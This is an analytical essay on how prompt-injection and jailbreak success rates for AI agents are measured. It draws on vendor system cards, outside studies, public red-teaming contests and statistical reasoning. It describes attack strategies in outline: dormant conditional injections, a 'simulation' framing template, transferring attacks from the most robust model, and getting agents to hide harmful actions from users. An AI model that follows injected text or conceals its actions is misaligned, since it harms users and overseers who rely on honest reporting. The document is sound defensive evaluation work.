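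The contrast between 18% and 94.6% is somewhat exaggerated, because 18% is an average over a large collection and 94.6% is the success rate of the best attack in one scenario. In the email scenario, the same method's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the model probably learned to resist attacks better in familiar settings than in new ones. The success rate of a different method, which adds random-looking strings to the text, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. The training clearly helped, but much less than the results from the old attacks suggested.

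CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had found a similar gap in January 2025, in the experiment where new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. That model, too, was significantly more robust than its predecessor against the old attacks. The team wrote the new attacks for office tasks, but they also worked elsewhere, including in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. The team also raised the average success rate across its five malicious tasks from 57% to 80% by attempting each one 25 times.

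Google and Anthropic have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages are history.

Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, an attack developed against the defended model did worse than one developed against the undefended model. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacker confusing feedback without stopping the best attacks. A tester whose adaptive attack fails should therefore also try attacks developed against an undefended version, because the search may simply have missed an attack that works.

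One of the eight defences did fairly well even against an attacker who adapted to it. It places a warning after the untrusted content, telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning in place, the strongest attack method in the calendar scenario succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that the warning may also stop the assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as giving a passport number to an airline.

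### How adaptive are Anthropic's tests?

Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 has three tests under the heading of adaptive attackers. These are the results with extended thinking:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
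| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000, and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

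Shade is an adaptive attacker, but it trained on the test scenarios against a set of earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to new ones, including Opus 5, whereas Google's methods adapted to Gemini 2.5 itself. Although Shade may have varied its attempts against Opus 5, the test therefore looks more like Google's first test of Gemini 2.5, which gave 18%. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade trained against, the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also favours Opus 5.

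The computer-use test seems more demanding in this respect, because Anthropic describes the attacker as optimised directly against the test cases, although it doesn't specify which model the attacker practised on. Opus 5 did about as well here as in the coding test, and its improvement on Opus 4.8 was just as large. This makes it less likely that the coding improvement came only from using an attacker trained on older models. But the test has only 14 scenarios, and all of Opus 5's failures came from one of them.

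The attacks in the browser test come from professional red-teamers. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but it also describes the 129 environments as curated and containing high-quality attacks, which suggests that at least some of the attacks were written in advance. The card doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded, or whether they ever worked with the safeguards turned on. If they did neither, the test measures how well existing attacks transfer to Opus 5 and its safeguards.

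This detail may affect how other models compare. In the browser test, Claude Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 0.93% of the time. In the coding test, the rates were 0.45% for Mythos 5 and 0.31% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 may really be far better at resisting attacks in a browser. The red-teamers may also have developed their attacks against models that resemble Mythos 5 more than Sonnet 5, in which case the ranking partly reflects their choice of target.

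The zero in the last column attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented it as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents. The result is impressive, but the model was tested with auto mode on, and most of the credit should go to this set of safeguards, Anthropic's strongest. Auto mode combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Even Opus 4.8, which failed almost a third of the time without safeguards, failed only once in 1,290 attempts with auto mode on.

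Many users will have a set-up between the last two columns. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork always runs with the probes, even for people who don't use auto mode, but the card has no browser result for the probes alone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the jobs people give a browser agent, a true scenario-level rate of about 2.3% could still produce no failures. The sample wasn't random, and someone who studies auto mode for a month may find an attack that these red-teamers did not.

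Earlier system cards included a live bug bounty, in which outside participants attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released that model's card, so the evidence published at the time lacked the test that most clearly involved people adapting their attacks to the model itself.

### Do the tests favour the attacker?

Anthropic describes the threat model in its tests, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can do, as "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises against the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers typically have neither advantage, because they don't know the deployment they are attacking and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. If that is right, the published rates overstate the danger to users.

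The tests make some things easier for the attacker. Anthropic chose the browser environments so that the agent always sees the attack, whereas a real agent might never open the page. Google's researchers similarly assumed that the agent retrieves the email containing the attack. An attacker who gets one chance at one person is also much less likely to succeed than a program with 200 attempts.

Anthropic's argument about the unknown deployment is less convincing. CAISI's attacks worked in environments they were not written for, and Google's worked in conversations the attacker had never seen, so neither attacker needed detailed knowledge of the victim. Attackers can also test any product sold to the public. For example, they can install the same browser extension as the victim, give it similar tasks and see what it does. A company's private agent, with its own tools and instructions, is much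 harder to reproduce, so Anthropic's argument has some force there.

Owning a copy also reduces the risk of detection, because the attacker can make the failed attempts on their own account and send the victim only the finished attack. Anthropic might notice the failed attempts, since the model runs on its servers, and close the account. But the attacker may not need many attempts. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of queries before search first succeeded was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. These figures leave out the scenarios that search never broke, and a current model with good safeguards would probably take more queries.

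Anthropic's system card points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. The attacker therefore gets many attempts, each on a different person's agent.

The reply also omits that the tests are in some ways harder on the attacker than real life. A real attacker would practise on the model the victim uses, but Shade was trained against older models for the coding test. Real attackers can also choose the task, wait for a new feature, or give up on the model and look for a weakness elsewhere in the product. The threat model is permissive about the scenario and the number of attempts but fairly strict about everything else, so 0.56% isn't a safe upper limit on the risk.

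### Outside studies from late 2026

Outside researchers have tested more recent models, though their studies differ in how far the attacker adapts. The cleanest comparison of static and adaptive attacks on Claude models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which studies jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, whose laboratory develops the open-source attack tool used in the study.

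Static disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An attacker model that rewrote its prompts after seeing the responses succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively. The static rates are per attempt rather than per request, and the study tried six static disguises on every request. But even if each of the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 had involved a different request, they would cover 1% of the requests, so the adaptive attack's success rate per request was at least eight times as high. Most of the attacker model's successes came within one or two rewrites.

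The newest model in the study, Fable 5.1, did worse than Fable 5, with an adaptive attack success rate of 8.8%. Franco warns that the attacker had also changed to a newer model, so some of the difference may come from a better attacker.

Attack success can depend heavily on whether the attacker sees the defender's responses. Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a smaller benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads those responses and changes its approach between rounds. When they counted only the first round, before the attacker had any feedback, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

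PromptArmor, which sells protection against prompt injection, advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. FrontierBreach's attacks start from chains of steps that PromptArmor's researchers found in real products. A program turns these chains into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. FrontierBreach seems closer to a newly written attack set than to an attacker who adapts to each model, but it doesn't rely on attacks that vendors have had months to study.

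With five attempts, the success rate was 10.0% for both Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error for the first three are about four percentage points, so their order means very little. On Gray Swan's fixed set, Opus 5's rate was only 2.0% within 15 attempts. Fresher attacks would be expected to succeed more often, but the tasks also differ and PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. Models also varied widely on this test, with rates of 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

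*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) reports the outside result that is hardest to reconcile with the vendors' low rates. Nassi tested injected instructions that lie dormant until a condition chosen by the attacker occurs. The tests covered nine agents, all finished products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, with 30 trials each. The success rates ranged from 43% to 83%. The same goals written as plain commands succeeded at most once in 30 trials (3%).

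The individual rates are rough because there were so few trials. A result of 13 successes out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 61%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 3% and 43%. The 3% rate also fits the vendors' own results, since models have learned to refuse plain commands. Nassi changed the form of the attack to avoid those refusals, and apparently didn't need a separate search for each product.

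The difference was smaller on models connected to live tools, outside the nine products, where dormant instructions succeeded 16.5% of the time on average and plain ones 2.4%. Nassi has an interest in showing that existing defences miss these attacks, because the same paper proposes a detector for them, DeFuse. DeFuse cut the success rate from 34.3% to 3.0%, with false alarms limited to 5%. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had first reported results at least as good, so the 3.0% will be stronger evidence once somebody has tried to write a dormant instruction that DeFuse doesn't recognise.

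## Open competitions and public challenges

Open competitions offer prizes for successful attacks. They can draw hundreds of people to attack the same model, and these people will try things that a vendor's testers, or a program working through variations, may miss. The organisers record failures as well as successes, so they can calculate an attack success rate. Readers can seldom calculate one from exploit reports, because researchers rarely publish how many attempts failed before one worked. But an exploit works on a real product, whereas competitors usually attack a simulation in which a commercial model reads an invented inbox through a harness written for the contest.

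CAISI argues that competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries than fixed tests do, particularly for models that already resist the known attacks.

### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, then the largest public competition of its kind, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, and Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports nearly 2,000 participants. Participants tried to produce 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, some by chatting with the agent and others through indirect injection, so the results don't measure indirect injection alone. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

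The top five competitors each finished with 924 unique breaks, even though about 97% of all attempts in the contest failed. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, there were 968 possible breaks, and each of the five found about 95% of them.

The organisers turned the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the challenge, reports an attack success rate close to 100% on the benchmark across all the agents tested. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark as too easy for its models.

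### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked

In late 2025, Gray Swan held a contest only on indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a graphical interface (8).

Each scenario starts in the middle of a conversation. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the competitor controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The competitor must get the assistant to mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. After the competitor writes the injected text, the model takes a single turn, which may include several tool calls. The competitor then sees the response.

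In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and every score had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they did not test concealment, and two used only the language model.

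Concealment matters because users can't object to something they never hear about. Many products show a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

The requirement also makes the published rates lower than the rates at which the models carried out harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the second judge in only about 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a company that would be harmed by a deleted file whether or not the agent mentioned it. By those figures, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, compared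 with 17 times by the published rates.

### What the competitors achieved

The competitors made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They succeeded against every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (4.8%) fell in between.

An attempt here is any attack a competitor tried on a model. Competitors could read the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000 attacks. The overall success rate would be 12.8% if measured against submissions.

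The success rates per scenario are much higher than the rates per attempt. After leaving out four scenarios from a trial round, Dziemian and colleagues report that competitors broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), even though only one in 200 attempts against it worked. Competitors broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, but Gemini's attack success rate was almost twice Kimi's. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its safety than its general ability does.

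Attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. The researchers based the coding scenarios on transcripts from real coding agents, and they suspect these scenarios resemble the material models see in safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios may make models look somewhat more vulnerable than they would be in a real product.

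### Many successes, fewer ideas

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. Gray Swan, which sells testing and monitoring, published the post on its website, but the data support the statement. If each model had only a few weaknesses and the competitors had used them up, the growth would have slowed.

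Two features of the contest helped sustain this growth, however. The organisers released the scenarios in waves, so competitors received new targets partway through. They also removed only exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, so someone with a working attack could succeed again by rewording it or using it in another scenario. Several models' totals rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because competitors had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The steady growth is good evidence that competitors could still find working attack texts after three weeks, but weaker evidence that they kept discovering new weaknesses.

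Dziemian and colleagues looked for repetition by grouping successful attacks with very similar wording. They found five groups containing 117 attacks, a small part of the total. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. With minimal changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks with different wording can still share an idea, however, and the researchers sorted all the attempts into only 27 strategies.

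Automated attacks seem even more repetitive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PIPETTE* that when two automated tools collected attacks, the larger collection produced the weaker defence. To find out whether the tools were still discovering anything new, they had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent. They then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of techniques and measured how well it explained attacks from a method neither tool had used.

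If a tool had kept finding new techniques, its collection should have explained these outside attacks better as it grew. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the tool with the smaller collection levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on another. The other tool's score stopped improving or fell after the first two of nine rounds. A third tool, which was rewarded for finding unfamiliar techniques, scored about 0.60 and 0.77. It had an advantage because its reward came from the same kind of score, but the result still suggests that the first two tools had missed a lot.

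The evidence that repetition weakens a defence is more limited. Only one of the four comparisons showed a large difference, with 19 broken tasks against 11. The other three differed by one or two tasks, one of them in the opposite direction. The experiment also used small models and no human attackers. The result is still a good reason to ask a vendor that advertises thousands of successful attacks how many techniques they represent.

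### Attacks that carry over

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

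An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses would therefore benefit from practising on the most robust one available. The exact percentages are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample. Competitors could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would.

The same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. Some of that drop is probably a real improvement, but the collection included attacks that people had developed specifically against the older model.

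### What the Arena's rates leave out

Competitors had help that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action the model had to take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

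The rates probably understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed, though. They average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The 2025 leaderboard shows how far the best competitors can be from the average. Attackers also had only a single turn, so they couldn't build up to a harmful request over several exchanges.

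Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking switched off, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. The effect of thinking is uncertain, because the researchers tested only Kimi K2 both ways. In the later transfer test, attacks on it succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. Most people who use these models for long tasks would have thinking switched on, so the Arena's results may not describe the versions they use.

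Competitors also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the effort was uneven. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers, so popularity is unlikely to explain the ranking. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second main wave. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models had the best results, but the hidden names would have made it hard for competitors to favour them.

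The organisers initially ran each attack only once. When they repeated the successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. Some of the 8,648 successes were therefore lucky, and some of the failures would presumably have worked on a second try.

### Vendors' live bounties

Vendors can use the same format to test a new model before or soon after its release. For Claude Sonnet 5's June 2026 system card, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bounty in which expert red-teamers attacked several companies' models in 11 new scenarios. The organisers again hid the models' identities. Each red-teamer could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could collect prizes for rewording the same attack.

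Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The rate was 1.41% for the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model. The Claude models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models ran in their normal configuration and may have had safeguards, so this difference didn't favour Claude. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were absent because the company had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive.

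We might expect experts attacking a model directly to do better than Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic uses in its own tests. Per attempt, they did much worse:

| Model and surface | Live bounty | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 0.41% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 0.07% | 7.14% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.1% | 0.31% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 0.07% | 2.25% |

All eight figures are for models without safeguards. The gap is probably mainly due to what counts as an attempt. Shade trained on the test scenarios before Anthropic measured its success rate, while the bounty's average included every failed idea that people tried while learning. The scenarios also differed, and the bounty had only four for coding and three for computer use. The figures therefore don't show that people are worse attackers. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a group of people outdid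 a program.

Anthropic first published results from a live bounty in its card for Opus 4.8. When it released the card for Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up that model's bounty and promised to add the results later. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on a live bounty.

### Six thousand emails and no secret

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The agent, Fiu, used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions telling it never to reveal the file or run commands because an email asked it to. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that about 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails in the first three days. *What happened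 after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total had reached 6,000 attempts by June and that nobody had obtained the secret.

Fiu was a working agent with a real inbox, which makes the challenge more realistic than the Arena in one respect. If Fiu had been as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 was on average in the Arena, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. No successes in 6,000 attempts would mean that the true success rate was probably below 0.05%, if the attempts were independent.

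The attempts weren't independent, though. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If we count the 2,000 people as the trials instead, the limit rises to 0.15%, and it applies only to similar participants using the same methods.

The agent's behavior also changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Most of the later attackers were therefore writing to an agent that expected an attack. The challenge provides little evidence about how Opus 4.6 would treat one malicious message among hundreds of harmless ones, which is what an ordinary email assistant might receive.

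Most attackers also got little or no feedback. Fiu could send email but was instructed not to without its owner's approval, and answering everyone would have cost too much. Irarrázaval thinks someone who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Jain, Hartmann and Li's results support this, since their attacker almost never succeeded before it had seen a response.

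Attackers in the challenge had only one goal, which was to obtain a file that the agent's instructions declared off limits. Such a request is easy to recognise as suspicious, whereas the Arena's attackers asked for actions that resembled the agent's normal work. Even in the Arena, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so it isn't very surprising that a newer Claude model never failed in this one. However, Fiu faced far more attempts than Opus 4.5 would have faced in a typical Arena scenario, where the average was about 325.

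Irarrázaval concludes that simple instructions were enough, but also suggests that the choice of a strong model is probably why nobody succeeded. Telling how much each contributed would require running the same model without the instructions, or a weaker model with them.

The result is evidence against the idea that anyone who can write a clever email can take over an agent. It surprised Willison, who takes it as a sign that the labs' training is making attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. That seems right, since the challenge shows only that a few thousand mostly casual attempts failed against one set-up. This is useful to know if casual attackers are the main concern.

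### A bounty on finished products

Neither the Arena nor Anthropic's bounty tested Claude with the protections customers get, and Fiu was one person's agent. A newer contest is closer to the conditions under which researchers find exploits. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for indirect injections against production agent harnesses. Reflection, which co-sponsors the bounty and has entered its own model, Beam, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

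The bounty was still under way when Reflection published its report in November 2026, so the report contains no results. If the organisers publish the number of failed attempts as well as successes, researchers will be able to calculate how often a large group of attackers gets through a complete agent, including any filters and permission checks.

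## What a low rate means for an attacker with many tries

Most published success rates are averages over many attacks. An attacker who can practise and choose among attacks cares more about the best one, which may work far more often than the average.

### The average attack and the best one

Take one product in a fixed set-up, and let p(a) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against it on a single attempt. A test uses some attacks more than others, so let w(a) be the share of all attempts that use attack *a*. An attack success rate is an estimate of the mean:

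mean success = the sum of w(a) × p(a) over all the attacks in the test

The attacker cares about a different quantity:

best success = the largest p(a) among all the attacks the attacker could find

Suppose a tester tries 200 malicious emails on an email assistant, each equally often. Of these, 198 never work, one works 10% of the time and one works 90% of the time. The mean success rate is (0.1 + 0.9) / 200, or 0.5%, even though the best email works 90% of the time. If the tester added 800 useless emails to the set, the mean would fall to 0.1%, but the assistant would be no safer.

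The mean success rate can't exceed that of the best attack in the test, so a high mean proves that a strong attack exists, but a low mean doesn't rule one out. If the mean is 0.5%, an attack that makes up a tenth of all attempts can't succeed more than 5% of the time, because a higher rate would by itself push the mean above 0.5%. An attack that makes up one attempt in 200, however, could succeed every time. The mean puts no limit on the success rate of an attack outside the test, because that attack isn't counted in it.

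In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran on it worked at least half the time. Those attacks were therefore at least roughly 100 times as effective as the average attempt.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

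1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this gives 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The formula often appears in arguments that a low success rate is worthless, and we can check it against results that give both the rate for a single attempt and the rate after many:

| Model and test, without added safeguards | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
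| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

The first four rows come from Anthropic's July system card. Sol ran on its public endpoint and may have had safeguards. The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6.

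The formula's estimate is too high in every row. For Opus 4.5, it is nearly right at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, so checking the formula only at 10 would make it seem more reliable than it is.

### Why successes cluster

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, and they clearly aren't. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario succeeded, so an attacker would have had an even chance of success within nine attempts. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't describe either case.

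Successful attacks were even more concentrated in the browser results. Without safeguards, about 48 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Each of those 11 had 10 attempts, so about 43% of the attempts there worked.

For a given average success rate, uneven risk across scenarios always lowers the number we should expect to break. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts at each of two scenarios. If attacks succeed 25% of the time in both, each scenario has a 94% chance of breaking. If they succeed 50% of the time in one and never in the other, the average is still 25%, but only one scenario can break. Repeat successes in the weak scenario don't add to the number broken. So the formula, applied to an average rate, gives an upper limit on the share of scenarios we should expect to break in a fixed number of equally good attempts.

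An attacker who learns from failure may do much better on later attempts than on the first, so a low rate isn't an upper limit on their chance of success. For example, Jain, Hartmann and Li's attacker almost never succeeded before it had seen a response.

The attempt-level and scenario-level rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The change is small enough to be chance, but it shows why a reader can't calculate one rate from the other. The 45 or so successes against Opus 5 in the coding test could all have come from one scenario or been spread across all 40.

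Researchers who study jailbreaks have tried to model this variation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown success probability with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a single curve of this kind didn't fit its data. Attacks elicited some harmful behaviours on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many not once in 100 attempts. The researchers had to add a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero before they could estimate what more attempts would achieve. That estimate depends heavily on whether the behaviours in this group are impossible to elicit or just very hard, and 100 failed attempts aren't enough to tell.

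Successful attacks can also cluster by type of work. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 had a 1.0% chance of success overall on the updated Gray Swan benchmark. The chance was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a company that only wants an agent to operate a graphical interface, the relevant figure is 4.1%.

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent the same harmful requests many times without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model judged the answers. If a grader wrongly records a success in 1% of attempts, it will report 87% of scenarios as broken after 200 attempts, even when no attack has worked. This is less of a worry in Anthropic's browser test, where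 a program checks what happened in the environment.

In September, Anthropic reported that coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time and broke 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 0.56% and 13 scenarios in July. The newer test included a fallback in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier suspects a dangerous cybersecurity or biology request. Shade had broken Opus 4.8 much more often in July, so the fallback probably explains much of the increase. Sonnet 5, which isn't on Anthropic's list of models with a fallback, stayed at 0.3%. At a 2.68% success rate, the formula predicts that practically all 40 scenarios would break, but only 27 did, so the successes still cluster.

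### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. We can ask how large p could be before this result became surprising, and statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Any true rate above 3/n would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

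For the 129 browser scenarios that nobody broke with auto mode on, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/129, or about 2.3%, on the share of similar scenarios that would break within 10 attempts.

Ten attempts at one scenario are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 10 scenarios, so a limit of 0.23%, calculated from all 1,290 attempts, would be too low. Without safeguards, attacks worked often in a few scenarios and never in the rest. Once an attempt has failed, another attempt at the same scenario will probably fail too, and adds little evidence about scenarios that nobody tested. Repeated attempts can catch an attack that works one time in five, but they don't count as independent trials. The zeros for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 don't lower the limit for Opus 5 either, since those are different models tested on the same 129 scenarios.

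*Depth, Not Breadth* seems to apply the same caution. Each set-up involved 10,000 attempts, but the paper's upper limit for a set-up with no successes is 3.6%. That is the limit for 100 independent trials, under a slightly stricter convention than the rule of three. Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent would have given about 0.04%. Similarly, the upper limit for the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code depends on how many of them repeated the same scenario.

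All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, because the calculation treats the trials as random draws from some population. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, static attacks broke none of about 80 scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, so the rule of three would have correctly given a limit of just under 4% for static attacks. The search attack, which that limit didn't cover, then broke 75%.

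According to Anthropic's September card, the attacks in its browser test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7. If the July test used the same attacks, the 2.3% is an upper limit only for attacks transferred from an older model, not for attacks developed against Opus 5 itself.

### Six successes in ten trials

Exploit reports can rest on too few trials to give a precise success rate. Suppose a researcher finds an email that makes an assistant leak a file, tries it 10 times and reports that it worked six times. The estimated success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 26%, six or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, six or fewer would occur about as often. With 60 successes in 100 trials, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%.

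For many purposes the wide interval doesn't matter, because an attack that leaks a company's files is a serious flaw whether it works a quarter of the time or almost every time. But the interval is too wide to show that a patch has halved the success rate or that one product is more vulnerable than another.

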